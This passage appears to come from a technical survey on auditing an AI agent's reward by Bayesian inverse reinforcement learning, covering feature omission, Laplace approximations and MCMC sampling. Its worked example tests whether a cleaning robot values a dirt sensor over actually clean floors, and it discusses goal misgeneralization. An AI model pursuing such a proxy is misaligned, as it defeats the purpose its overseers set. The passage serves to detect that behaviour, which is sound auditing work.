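The weights on the listed features sometimes reflect the effect of a missing one. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, describe a row of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and an observer whose only feature marks the middle cell. The agent heads for the right-hand end and then alternates between the last two cells. In a long run, it repeatedly returns to the fourth cell and each time turns away from the middle, so the posterior will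 favour a negative weight on the middle cell. The auditor would conclude that the agent avoids the middle, when it is actually drawn to the right. The only evidence against this conclusion is in the runs that start on the left, where the agent walks through the middle cell, and an auditor who looked only at the overall fit could easily miss it.

Haug and colleagues measure such a blind spot by its "teaching risk". When the list leaves some features out, the teaching risk is the length of the omitted part of the true weight vector, once the whole vector is scaled to length one. If the true weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and the list lacks the second feature, the risk is 0.8. Two policies that look identical to the observer differ in true value by at most the risk times the distance between their full feature expectations.

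They also prove that if the risk is above zero, the agent's optimal policy looks suboptimal under every reward the observer can express. This would make any relevant omission detectable in principle, but the proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In a finite MDP, this set has flat faces and corners. A policy at a corner is optimal for a range of weight vectors, some of which may give the missing feature no weight. The observer then cannot detect the omission from the agent's optimal behaviour. Even when an omission is detectable in principle, a slight one looks like slight noise. Bobu and colleagues expect this confusion to be more common with richer sets of candidate rewards, which can explain more of the data.

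### Features that always occur together

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. "Yellow" and "line" always occurred in the same place, so the agent's behaviour in training could depend only on the sum of their weights. As an auditor observed more training mazes, the posterior would narrow around a value for the sum, but the difference between the weights would stay as uncertain as it was in the prior. With a Gaussian prior that treats both features alike, the MAP estimate would give them equal weights. This equal split comes entirely from the prior, so it isn't evidence that the agent values both features.

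The researchers then gave the agent mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the route to the gem ran through the line. These choices would shift most of the weight to colour.

An auditor can spot the problem before fitting by checking whether the two features ever vary separately among the agent's options. After fitting, the problem appears as a strong negative correlation between the two weights, which a list of separate estimates and error bars would not show.

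If a feature never varies, the posterior for its weight is the same as the prior. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) covers the cases in between by giving each feature its own rationality parameter. Where this parameter is close to zero, demonstrations provide no information about the feature's weight. An estimated weight of zero therefore probably means that the agent is indifferent to the feature if the posterior is narrow, but if the posterior is as wide as the prior, the auditor has learned nothing about the feature.

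These warning signs disappear if only one of the paired features is on the list. An auditor of the maze agent who listed "line" but not "yellow" would find a good fit, a high β and a narrow posterior, and would wrongly conclude that the agent pursues lines. No further data from the training mazes could correct this. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found a related problem in preference learning, where irrelevant features that correlated with the true reward led models to learn the wrong one. Listing only the wrong feature of a pair is the most dangerous way for a feature list to fail in an audit, because the posterior looks exactly as it would if the answer were right.

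### Rewards that depend on combinations or on the past

In a weighted sum, the effect of one feature cannot depend on another. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, give the example of a driver who goes as fast as possible, but no more than twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. If the reward has one weight for speed and one for being near police, the closest fit may be a driver who likes speed and mildly dislikes being near police, regardless of how fast the driver is going.

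Their "objectworld", a grid scattered with coloured objects, has a reward that no choice of weights can reproduce. The reward is positive near objects of both colour 1 and colour 2, negative near colour 1 alone, and zero elsewhere, including near colour 2 alone. If these values are +1, −1 and 0, the weight for colour 1 must be −1 and the weight for colour 2 must be 0, but the two must also add up to +1 where both colours are nearby.

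More data of the same kind will narrow the posterior around a compromise set of weights. The width of the posterior reflects how well the data separate the candidates, not whether any of them is right. To notice the problem, the auditor has to compare predicted and observed choices separately for each combination of features, such as driving fast near police and driving fast elsewhere. The auditor can then fix it by adding the product of the two features to the list. In the objectworld example, a weight of 2 on the product makes the reward linear again. But 20 features have 190 pairwise products, and many of them will hardly vary independently in the data.

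Rewards that depend on past events cause a similar problem. Suppose a robot fetches coffee from a machine and takes it to an office. In the corridor between them, it moves towards the machine when empty-handed and towards the office when carrying a cup. If the auditor's states don't record whether the robot is carrying a cup, it appears to move at random, and the posterior will favour weights near zero. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which methods without memory often inferred no reward in such tasks.

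This failure is easy to test for. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) proves that if an agent's action probabilities in the same state differ after two different pasts, the reward must depend on which past occurred. The proof assumes that the agent is optimal for a fixed reward, so the test could give a wrong result for an agent that was still learning. If the auditor can guess what matters, such as whether the agent is carrying coffee, adding it to the state and the features makes the reward a weighted sum again.

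### What it means to read a weight

When a person has chosen the features, the weights describe rates of exchange between them. An assistant with a weight of 2 for passing a test and −0.5 for each extra minute of computing should accept up to four extra minutes to pass one more test. An auditor can compare this rate with the one the developers intended. The sizes of the weights depend on the units, so measuring distance in kilometres instead of metres multiplies its weight by 1,000 without changing the reward. Auditors can avoid misleading comparisons by expressing every feature in standard deviations.

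A feature's weight can be interpreted only if the feature measures what its name suggests. If a feature called "honesty" actually counts hedging phrases, its weight is easy to misread. Choosing features by hand also takes work, and it is easy to leave some out. Arora and Doshi treat an incomplete feature list as a separate problem, in which the learner must find the missing features as well as the reward.

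A language model's embeddings, the long lists of numbers that represent a text internally, can be used as features. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) averages these numbers over each output and fits a linear reward to the result. The list is long enough to capture properties that nobody thought to name, but the individual weights mean little because they depend on the choice of axes. Suppose a reward has weight 1 on one coordinate and 0 on another. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates with weights of about 0.71 each, so both now appear to matter equally. Every output keeps the same reward, and a Gaussian prior with the same width in every direction gives both weight vectors the same density.

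Bou and colleagues describe their linear reward as "interpretable but restrictive". When the features are embeddings, an auditor can interpret only the reward for a whole output. The auditor can read the texts that score highest and lowest, or change one property of a text and see how the score moves. This tests the auditor's guesses about the reward, whereas the weight on a named feature shows a trade-off directly.

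Learning the features from the agent's behaviour doesn't remove the problem. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the smallest set of features that can explain an agent whose reward changes over time. Mixing these features in any reversible way gives another set that explains the agent equally well, so someone still has to decide what the features represent.

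### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Levine and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which situations with similar feature values tend to have similar rewards. The method also learns how relevant each feature is, so it can largely ignore irrelevant ones. In objectworlds of 32 by 32 cells, it needed only 16 example paths of eight steps to find rewards that led to policies as good as those from the true reward. The linear method remained worse even with more examples. On the simulated highway with discrete features, the Gaussian process was modestly better than the linear method on the training roads but much better on new ones. The linear reward fitted the training roads without capturing the rule about police.

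Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these tasks to be hard for linear methods, which should do about as well as the Gaussian process when good features are available. The Gaussian process also takes longer to fit, since its computing time grows with the cube of the number of reference points that describe the reward. The search can get stuck on a local peak, so they restarted it from random positions. They used the most probable reward and left the uncertainty in new situations to future work. An auditor can learn from the result which features matter, but needs plots to see in which direction and in what combinations they affect the reward.

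To infer rewards that depend on past events, Topper and colleagues use a "reward machine", a small diagram of nodes in which events such as "picked up coffee" move the agent from one node to another. The reward depends on the current node and event. They add the history of events to each observed choice and treat the pair of state and node as the new state, so the Boltzmann likelihood applies as before. They search for the single most probable machine because an average of two diagrams has no clear meaning.

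They tested this in three grid worlds by training a new agent on the inferred machine. In a task with one kind of coffee, the new agent earned 0.68 per run, against 0.55 for the deliberately noisy demonstrator. With weak and strong coffee, it earned 2.0 against 1.37. In a recharging task, both earned 1.0. The inferred machines led to good behaviour, but they may still have differed from the originals.

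The method requires the number of nodes, the possible reward values and the relevant events in advance. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) does not require the events, but its guarantee requires the agent's action probabilities after histories of up to |S|u² steps, where |S| is the number of states and u is the largest number of nodes allowed. With 100 states and at most four nodes, that is 1,600 steps.

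A reward function written as code can express both combinations and memory. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write reward functions as Python programs. It keeps the programs that best separate the demonstrator's states from those of a random agent, and the model revises them after seeing the states they misclassified. On 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of simple grid tasks with written instructions, eight demonstrations per level were enough to produce programs that separated held-out states perfectly. A single agent trained on the inferred reward for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% with the true reward and 31% for an imitation method that had 2,000 demonstrations per task.

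But perfect separation does not guarantee the right reward. On a new level where the agent had to open a matching door, agents trained on the program succeeded 35% of the time, while those trained on the true reward succeeded 79%. The program may have been wrong, or it may have been a correct reward that gave agents too little guidance as they learned, a problem Sapora and colleagues observed on other levels. In simulated robot control, the search took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task, and the method had trouble with the humanoid robot, whose state is a long array of numbers.

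A program is easier to read than a vector of weights, but GRACE returns only the best program and gives no probabilities for the alternatives. Sapora and colleagues suggest that GRACE needs so few demonstrations because the language model has strong prior knowledge. That knowledge is a risk in an audit because, if an agent's behaviour fits both an obvious goal and a strange one, the model will probably write down the obvious one, which is usually what the developers intended. An auditor could instead ask the model for many different programs, add the conditions those programs test to the feature list, and use the linear posterior to check which programs can be distinguished using the data.

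## The Laplace approximation, with a worked example

An auditor who has a prior and a likelihood can calculate the height of the posterior at any set of reward weights, but most audit questions require integrating the posterior over a region. For example, the probability that one weight is larger than another is the integral of the posterior over every set of weights where that is true. With two weights, a computer can approximate the integral by evaluating the posterior on a fine grid and adding up the results. With 20 weights and 100 grid points for each, the grid would have 100²⁰ points, which is too many to evaluate.

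The Laplace approximation avoids the integral by replacing the posterior with a Gaussian that matches it near its peak. A Gaussian needs only a centre and a covariance matrix, and simple formulas then give the probability of any comparison between weights.

### From a peak to a Gaussian

Let ℓ(w) be the logarithm of the posterior density of the reward weights w, leaving out constants:

ℓ(w) = log P(O | w) + log P(w).

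The auditor first finds the MAP estimate ŵ, the weights at which ℓ is highest, usually by starting somewhere and repeatedly moving uphill. The next step is to expand ℓ around ŵ to second order. The slope is zero at a peak, so the first-order term disappears:

ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ(ŵ) − ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ at ŵ with its sign reversed, and it measures how sharply the log posterior curves downwards in each direction. Taking the exponential of both sides gives

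P(w | O) ∝ exp(−½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)), approximately,

which is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. Where the curvature is strong, moving away from ŵ quickly makes the weights improbable, so the variance is small. Where the log posterior is nearly flat, the variance is large.

### The gradient and curvature in the maximum-entropy model

Both steps are especially simple in Ziebart and colleagues' trajectory model when transitions are deterministic and the reward is linear in the features. The log probability of one trajectory is w·φ(ξ) − log Z(w), where Z(w) is the model's denominator. Differentiating log Z gives

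∇ log Z(w) = Σ φ(ξ′) exp(w·φ(ξ′)) / Z(w) = E_w[φ],

the average feature totals that the model expects from an agent with weights w. When w changes, the probability of each trajectory changes at the rate P(ξ′ | w)(φ(ξ′) − E_w[φ]). Differentiating a second time therefore gives E_w[φφᵀ] − E_w[φ]E_w[φ]ᵀ, which is the covariance of the feature totals.

Suppose the auditor has n trajectories from the same starting state and a Gaussian prior with mean w₀ and covariance Σ₀. Then

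∇ℓ(w) = Σ φ(ξᵢ) − n E_w[φ] − Σ₀⁻¹(w − w₀)

H = n Cov_w[φ] + Σ₀⁻¹, evaluated at ŵ.

The gradient is the observed feature totals minus the expected ones, plus a term that pulls the weights towards the prior mean. If the agent cleaned more floors than the current weights predict, the weight on clean floors goes up. The curvature is the covariance of the feature totals plus the prior precision, which is the inverse of the prior's covariance. If the trajectories start in different states, each start has its own expectation and covariance, and the auditor adds them up. If the rationality parameter β is not 1, the auditor multiplies the data's part of the gradient by β and the data's part of the curvature by β².

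When a feature hardly varies among the agent's plausible trajectories, the covariance term adds almost no curvature in that direction, so we learn little about that feature's weight from the agent's behaviour.

A covariance matrix never has negative variance in any direction, so the log likelihood never curves upwards. The Gaussian prior adds some downward curvature everywhere, so the posterior has exactly one peak, which any careful uphill method will find. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues mention a refinement that makes better use of limited data, but its log likelihood may curve upwards in places, so the posterior may have more than one peak.

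Computing E_w[φ] by listing trajectories is impractical because their number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues use two passes instead. The backward pass starts from the end and computes, for each state, the sum of exponentiated rewards over all the ways of continuing from it. The ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. The forward pass starts from the initial state and uses those probabilities to compute how often the agent is expected to visit each state. According to Shah and colleagues, the amount of computation is roughly proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the trajectory length. The covariance takes a little more work, and can be estimated by sampling trajectories from the fitted model and measuring how their feature totals vary together.

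The step-by-step Boltzmann model gives expressions of the same form. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) derive the gradient for demonstrators who can see something the learner cannot, such as which of two doors hides a tiger. At each observed step, the gradient depends on the difference between the successor features of the chosen action and their average over all actions, weighted by the model's probabilities. They then use the Laplace approximation for the posterior over weights.

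Their theorem mistakenly gives the covariance as the second-derivative matrix of the log posterior. The correct covariance is the negative inverse of that matrix. The error doesn't affect the agents they train, whose policies depend only on the mean weights, but an auditor needs the covariance as much as the mean.

### A cleaning robot

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a cleaning robot values clean floors or only a dirt sensor that reads "clean". The two features are "floor cleaned" and "sensor reads clean", each 1 or 0, with weights w₁ and w₂. The auditor sets β = 1 and uses the prior N(0, 4I), so the weights are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

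In ordinary operation, the robot chooses between cleaning, with features (1, 1), and doing nothing, with features (0, 0). It cleans in 18 of 20 choices. With only two options, the model's probability of cleaning is p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w₁ + w₂))), and the log posterior is

ℓ(w) = 18 log p + 2 log(1 − p) − (w₁² + w₂²)/8.

The observed total of each feature is 18 and the expected total is 20p, so the gradient is zero when

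18 − 20p = w₁/4 and 18 − 20p = w₂/4.

The two weights must therefore be equal. Trying w₁ = w₂ = 1.03 gives p = 0.887 and an expected total of 17.74. The left side is then 0.26, which matches 1.03/4 to two decimal places, so the MAP weights are about (1.03, 1.03). Without the prior, p would be exactly 0.9 and the weights would sum to 2.20 instead of 2.06.

For the curvature, the feature vector is (1, 1) with probability p and (0, 0) otherwise. Both features have variance p(1 − p) = 0.100, and since they always change together, their covariance is 0.100 too. Twenty choices contribute 2.00 to every entry of the matrix, and the prior adds 0.25 on the diagonal:

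H = [2.25, 2.00; 2.00, 2.25], with the two rows separated by a semicolon.

Inverting it gives each weight a variance of 2.12 and the pair a covariance of −1.88. The variance of the sum w₁ + w₂ is then 2 × 2.12 − 2 × 1.88, or 0.47 with unrounded values, so its standard deviation is about 0.69. The variance of the difference w₂ − w₁ is 2 × 2.12 + 2 × 1.88 = 8, which gives a standard deviation of 2.83, the same as in the prior. The auditor has learned that the robot values the combination but has learned nothing about which part of it matters, so the probability that the sensor weight is larger is still 0.5.

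If the auditor used H as the covariance by mistake, the sum would have a standard deviation of 2.92 and the difference one of 0.71. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the robot's behaviour determines the difference more precisely than the sum.

The auditor now sets up 10 choices in which each option has only one of the two features. The robot can clean the floor but leave the sensor smudged, so the sensor still reads "dirty" (features (1, 0)), or it can wipe the sensor and leave the floor alone (features (0, 1)). It wipes the sensor in 9 of the 10 choices.

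Let q be the model's probability of choosing the sensor, 1/(1 + exp(−(w₂ − w₁))). The observed totals are now 19 for the floor and 27 for the sensor, and the conditions for the peak are

19 − 20p − 10(1 − q) = w₁/4

27 − 20p − 10q = w₂/4.

Adding the equations leaves only the sum of the weights, and subtracting them leaves only the difference. The sum stays at 2.06. The difference must satisfy 9 − 10q = (w₂ − w₁)/8, which gives w₂ − w₁ = 1.95 and q = 0.876. The MAP weights are therefore about (0.06, 2.01). As a check, the expected total for the floor is 17.74 + 1.24 = 18.99, which is below the observed 19 by about 0.01, and 0.06/4 is also about 0.01.

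The new choices add 10q(1 − q) = 1.09 to both diagonal entries of H and subtract it from the off-diagonal entries. The variance of the difference falls from 8 to 0.82, which gives a standard deviation of 0.91. The mean difference is 1.95/0.91 = 2.15 standard deviations above zero, so the Gaussian probability that the sensor weight is larger is about 0.98.

| Mean ± standard deviation | Prior | After 20 ordinary choices | After 10 further choices |
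|---|---|---|---|
| Floor weight, w₁ | 0 ± 2 | 1.03 ± 1.46 | 0.06 ± 0.57 |
| Sensor weight, w₂ | 0 ± 2 | 1.03 ± 1.46 | 2.01 ± 0.57 |
| Sum | 0 ± 2.83 | 2.06 ± 0.69 | 2.06 ± 0.69 |
| Sensor minus floor | 0 ± 2.83 | 0 ± 2.83 | 1.95 ± 0.91 |
| Probability that w₂ > w₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

The table's firm finding is that the sensor matters more to the robot than clean floors do. The floor weight of 0.06 has a standard deviation of 0.57, so the robot may moderately like or dislike clean floors, and the table does not show that it is indifferent to them.

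### When a Gaussian is justified

The usual justification for the Laplace approximation is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under certain conditions, the posterior approaches a Gaussian as the data increase, because the likelihood becomes so sharply peaked that only its curvature at the top matters. An auditor has only finite data, however, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the remaining error.

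Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, prove bounds on this error that an analyst can compute from the data without knowing the true parameters. Applied to reward weights, their main conditions are that a single set of weights fits the data best and that weights far from it fit clearly worse, so that no other peak holds much probability. Near the best fit, the log likelihood must be smooth, with a bounded third derivative, so that the second-order expansion stays accurate for some distance, and the prior density must not drop to zero. The posterior doesn't need to curve downwards everywhere. One of their examples is logistic regression, which is the same calculation as fitting reward weights to choices between two options.

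Kasprzak and colleagues also warn that the usual measure of error can mislead. This measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is 0.01, the probability that the sensor weight is larger is wrong by at most one percentage point. But the mean can still be far off, because moving 1% of the probability to a point 1,000 units away shifts the mean by 10. They therefore derive separate limits on the errors in means and covariances. An auditor needs a limit on total variation distance to report the probability of a comparison between weights, but needs the limits for means and covariances to report the weights with error bars.

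The robot's first 20 choices don't meet these conditions, because every pair of weights with a sum of 2.20 fits them equally well. Observing 2,000 choices of the same kind, with the robot cleaning 1,800 times, would reduce the standard deviation of the sum to 0.07 but leave that of the difference at 2.83. The Gaussian is exact for the difference only because the prior was Gaussian. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the difference would not become Gaussian however large the sample, so a large sample justifies the approximation only in directions where the data identify the weights.

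Kasprzak and colleagues derived bounds on the distance between the Gaussian and the exact posterior that hold even when the model is wrong. But if the auditor has misjudged how the robot chooses, the exact posterior is misleading, and a Gaussian that closely matches it is misleading too.

### Several peaks, and kinks where the policy changes

Unlike the trajectory model, the Boltzmann model can give a posterior with more than one peak, because the policy behind its optimal Q-values changes with the weights. Suppose a robot can stay in a corridor, which is worth 0, or enter a storeroom, where it can either recharge (weight w₁) or pick up a parcel (weight w₂). The prior is again N(0, 4I) and β = 1. Ignoring discounting, the optimal Q-value of entering is the larger of w₁ and w₂. The auditor logged that the robot entered 18 times out of 20, but not what it did inside.

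At least one of the weights is probably high, but we can't tell from the log which one. The posterior has one peak at (1.95, 0) and another at (0, 1.95). An uphill search finds whichever peak is nearer its starting point. If it finds the first, the Laplace approximation gives an 82% probability that the robot values recharging more, although by symmetry the correct probability is 50%.

A kink runs between the peaks along the line w₁ = w₂, where the better choice in the storeroom switches. Only w₁ affects the fit on one side of the line, and only w₂ affects it on the other. A second derivative measured at one peak contains no information about the other side. A peak can also lie on the kink. If the robot had entered only twice in 20 choices, the MAP weights would be about (−1.78, −1.78), where the slope changes abruptly and H doesn't exist.

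Choi and Kim prove that optimal Q-values are differentiable almost everywhere, so the kinks take up no volume and an uphill search will rarely land exactly on one along the way. For each policy it finds, their search also stores the region of rewards for which that policy is optimal. As long as the search stays inside a stored region, it doesn't need to solve the planning problem again.

The search may still end on a minor peak, but in Choi and Kim's experiments the peak it found gave a better policy than the posterior mean estimated by sampling. They observed 10 trajectories of 50 steps in a grid of 24 by 24 cells and inferred 36 reward weights using the correct Gaussian prior. The value of the peak's policy was 0.16 below that of the demonstrator's, and the value of the posterior mean's policy was 2.21 below. With 144 weights, the losses were 0.45 and 0.54. In both cases, the two estimates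 were about equally far from the true weights. These results support using the peak as an estimate, but they don't test the Gaussian around it, since a good policy can come from a peak with only half of the probability around it.

An auditor can start the search from many random points and compare the peaks found. If there are several, a weighted mixture of Gaussians, one for each peak, approximates the posterior better than any single Gaussian. In the storeroom example, the two Gaussians would have equal weight, and the mixture would restore the 50%.

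### Bounds and skew

A peak at the edge of the prior's range causes a different error. Suppose an auditor gives a single weight a uniform prior between −3 and 3, as Ramachandran and Amir do for rewards, and the robot picks the option with that feature 10 times out of 10. The likelihood keeps rising as the weight increases, so the MAP estimate is 3, where the posterior's slope isn't zero. A Gaussian centred there would put half of its probability above 3, which the prior rules out. A Gaussian prior avoids this because, as the weight grows, the fall in the prior eventually outweighs the small gain in likelihood, so the peak is at a finite weight.

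Skew is the most common failure and the hardest to notice, because the calculation runs without any warning. In the cleaning-robot example, the exact posterior splits into one factor for the sum of the weights and another for their difference, so numerical integration can check the Gaussian approximation. The difference has an exact mean of 2.24 and standard deviation of 1.01, compared with 1.95 and 0.91 under the Gaussian. The Gaussian overstates the probability that the floor weight is the larger (1.6%, compared with an exact 0.3%) and understates the probability that the difference exceeds 4 (1.2%, compared with an exact 5.4%).

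The errors go in opposite directions because the exact posterior has a long upper tail. When the sensor weight is already large, increasing it further hardly changes the predicted choices, so the posterior falls slowly at high values. It falls much faster at low values, which conflict with nine of the ten choices. The exact figure strengthens the auditor's main conclusion in this example, but an auditor who used the Gaussian to rule out an extreme preference would understate its probability by a factor of more than four.

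This skew fades as informative choices accumulate, but it can persist when there are many weights and few observations for each. Kasprzak and colleagues mention a later proposal to correct the Gaussian for skew in high-dimensional problems. Sampling from the exact posterior is a more general way to check the approximation.

### Comparing feature lists

The same quantities help an auditor to choose between models, such as rival lists of features. The "evidence" for a model, also called its marginal likelihood, is the average probability of the data over the model's prior. Integrating the Laplace approximation gives

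log P(O) ≈ log P(O | ŵ) + log P(ŵ) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det H,

where d is the number of weights. The first term rewards a good fit. Together, the others penalise a model for spreading its prior over weights that the data then rule out, so an extra feature has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself.

For the robot's 30 choices, the auditor can compare a model with both features, one with only the sensor and one with only the floor, using a prior standard deviation of 2 for every weight. The approximate evidence is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ for both features, 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ for the sensor alone and 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the floor alone. If the auditor initially considered the two single-feature models equally likely, the sensor-only model is now about 19,000 times more probable than the floor-only model. After the first 20 choices, these two models had equal evidence, because the sensor and floor features had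 the same values in all of those choices.

The sensor-only model also beats the full model, by 3.5 to 1, although the two fit almost equally well. The full model is penalised because the data narrowed the floor weight's standard deviation from 2 to 0.57, a factor of 3.5, while including that weight barely improved the fit. Exact integration gives a ratio of 3.3 to 1, so the approximation is good enough here.

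However, the ratio depends on the width of the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the same data would favour the sensor-only model by about 16 to 1, because a wider prior puts more probability on floor weights that fit the data poorly. The posterior for the weights changes far less. An auditor who reports a model comparison should therefore repeat it with several priors, and shouldn't take a ratio of 3 or even 16 as proof that the robot's reward function gives floors no weight.

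### Other methods named after Laplace

The name Laplace also appears in the Laplacian prior that Ramachandran and Amir suggest, which penalises the absolute size of each reward. This is a choice of prior, so an auditor can use it with any method of computing the posterior. Ziebart and colleagues reach a similar penalty for a different reason. They cite a result that allowing for sampling error in the observed feature totals amounts to penalising the absolute size of the weights.

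The Laplacian prior and the Laplace approximation don't combine well. The prior has a sharp point at zero and often holds unimportant weights at exactly zero, where the second derivative that the approximation needs doesn't exist. The Laplacian is also used as a prior for quantities other than reward. Zheng et al., in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, use it for the reliability of each recorded action, so that their method can identify and discard occasional bad data.

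The second use is harder to distinguish, because it is also a Laplace approximation, but of a different integral. When actions are continuous, such as the steering angles of a car, the denominator Z in the trajectory model is an integral over all possible sequences of actions. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, approximate it by expanding the total reward to second order around the observed path. If g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the m action values and K is its second-derivative matrix with the sign reversed, the approximate log likelihood of the path is

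−½ gᵀK⁻¹g + ½ log det K − (m/2) log 2π.

A reward function scores well on this measure if the observed path lies close to a peak of the reward (small g) and the peak is steep (large K). The Gaussian here is over the actions the agent might have taken under one candidate reward, whereas the Gaussian in the rest of this section is over the candidate rewards. Levine and Koltun use theirs only to find the most likely weights, but an auditor could then fit the other Gaussian around those weights.

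The method needs no global planning, which makes it practical for robots with many joints. It also needs only locally optimal behaviour, so it can learn from a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. This tolerance is a drawback in an audit, because the method compares the observed path only with small variations on it. If an agent passes up an entirely different course of action, the method does not use that choice as evidence about its reward.

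### Laplace posteriors in preference learning

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, November 2025) applies the Laplace approximation to the reward models used in RLHF. The aim is to measure how uncertain such a model is about a comparison and to focus people's effort on judging informative ones.

H is impractical to compute for a whole neural network. Its number of entries is the square of the number of parameters, so a network with 70 million parameters has an H with about 5 quadrillion entries. Computing it also takes a full pass over the data, which keep growing during training. The log posterior may also curve upwards in some directions, in which case H doesn't give a valid Gaussian. Cercola and colleagues instead freeze the language model inside the reward model and treat only the last layer, with about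 512 parameters, as uncertain. H then has about 262,000 entries, and they can compute it exactly.

The last layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers produced by the rest of the network, which is frozen. Those numbers are the features and the last layer's parameters are the weights, so the calculation is the same as for the cleaning robot, but with 512 features instead of two.

They first tested the method against one based on Gaussian processes, using a standard optimisation problem, the Rosenbrock function. The program learns only which of two points is better. Each method had up to ten hours. In two dimensions, the new method's final error was 44% lower on average over five runs. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian-process method ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the new one completed all 4,000. In a second experiment, with a small language model and a public dataset of human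 preferences, they report better results than standard RLHF from the same amount of feedback.

The competing method in the optimisation tests also used a Laplace approximation, and it was so slow that it completed only about 850 comparisons in the time allowed for the two-dimensional problem. The tests therefore show that a last-layer posterior takes little computation and is useful for choosing questions, but not whether its probabilities are accurate, which an auditor would need to know.

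An auditor could fit the same kind of model to an agent's choices instead of a person's. The resulting Gaussian would describe uncertainty about how the frozen features combine, while treating the features as certain. If the network gave "floor cleaned" and "sensor reads clean" the same feature values, no set of last-layer weights could assign them different rewards, but the posterior could still be narrow.

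## Sampling and variational methods for the posterior

A single Gaussian approximation to the posterior misses second peaks and long tails. An auditor who needs to capture these can draw a large sample of reward functions from the posterior. If 3,000 of 10,000 sampled reward functions rank the dirt sensor above clean floors, the posterior probability of that ranking is about 30%, whatever the posterior's shape.

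The Boltzmann likelihood requires planning again for each candidate reward, which is quick in a small grid. But in environments that need neural networks, training one network can take hours, and a sampler would have to repeat the training thousands of times, as Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The methods below differ mainly in how they carry out or avoid this repeated planning.

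### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that in the long run visits each candidate reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward vectors with spacing δ:

1. Start at a random grid point R and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.
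2. Pick a neighbouring grid point R̃ at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of π under R̃. With the policy fixed, they are linear in the rewards, so this step needs no planning.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one π picks, π is no longer optimal. Run policy iteration again, starting from π. The new policy usually differs only slightly, so a few rounds are enough.
5. Move to R̃ with probability min(1, P(R̃ | O) / P(R | O)), and otherwise stay at R. Record the current reward and return to step 2.

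In the example of the robot at the junction, let γ = 0.9 and β = 1, with a uniform prior and one observed right turn. When the walk is at a charger reward of 2 and a shelf reward of 3, the Q-values are 1.8 for left and 2.43 for right. If the walk proposes raising the charger reward to 3, the Q-value for left rises to 2.7 and the optimal policy changes. The probability of the observed right turn falls from 0.65 to 0.43, so the walk accepts the move 66% of the time. It would always accept lowering the charger reward to 1, because that makes the right turn more probable.

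The samples are reliable only if the walk runs long enough. For a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax, Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk comes within ε of its target in O(N² log 1/ε) steps, where N is the number of states. The proof requires Rmax to shrink in proportion to 1/N, because the general bound contains the factor

exp(4βN·Rmax / (1 − γ)),

which grows exponentially with N if Rmax stays fixed. With Rmax = 1/N the factor is constant, but for β = 1 and γ = 0.9 the constant is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the theorem can't tell an auditor how long to run the walk.

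The condition on Rmax also limits how much the data can affect the posterior. The proof bounds the likelihood as if there were no more observations than states. The log-likelihood then varies by at most 2β/(1 − γ) over all the candidate rewards, however large N is, so the theorem covers only posteriors in which the total evidence stays within a fixed bound. The proof also omits the likelihood's denominator, although a similar argument works with it included if the constants are larger.

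In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues timed PolicyWalk on grids of different sizes. Successive steps of a walk resemble each other, so they measured the time per "effective sample", which is equivalent to one independent draw. Each effective sample took 0.86 seconds in a grid with 9 states, 9 seconds with 36 states and 246 seconds with 144. In the 144-state grid, 1,000 effective samples would take almost three days.

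### Sampling several rewards at once

An auditor may have a pool of records from agents with different rewards, or from one agent whose reward depends on the context. Fitting a single reward would then give an average that describes none of them. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, infer the number of rewards along with the rewards themselves. Their sampler alternates between assigning trajectories to groups and updating each group's reward. It favours assigning a trajectory to a large group whose reward explains it well, with some chance of opening a new group. It then proposes a small change to each group's reward weights and accepts or rejects it as PolicyWalk does. Computing each likelihood still requires planning.

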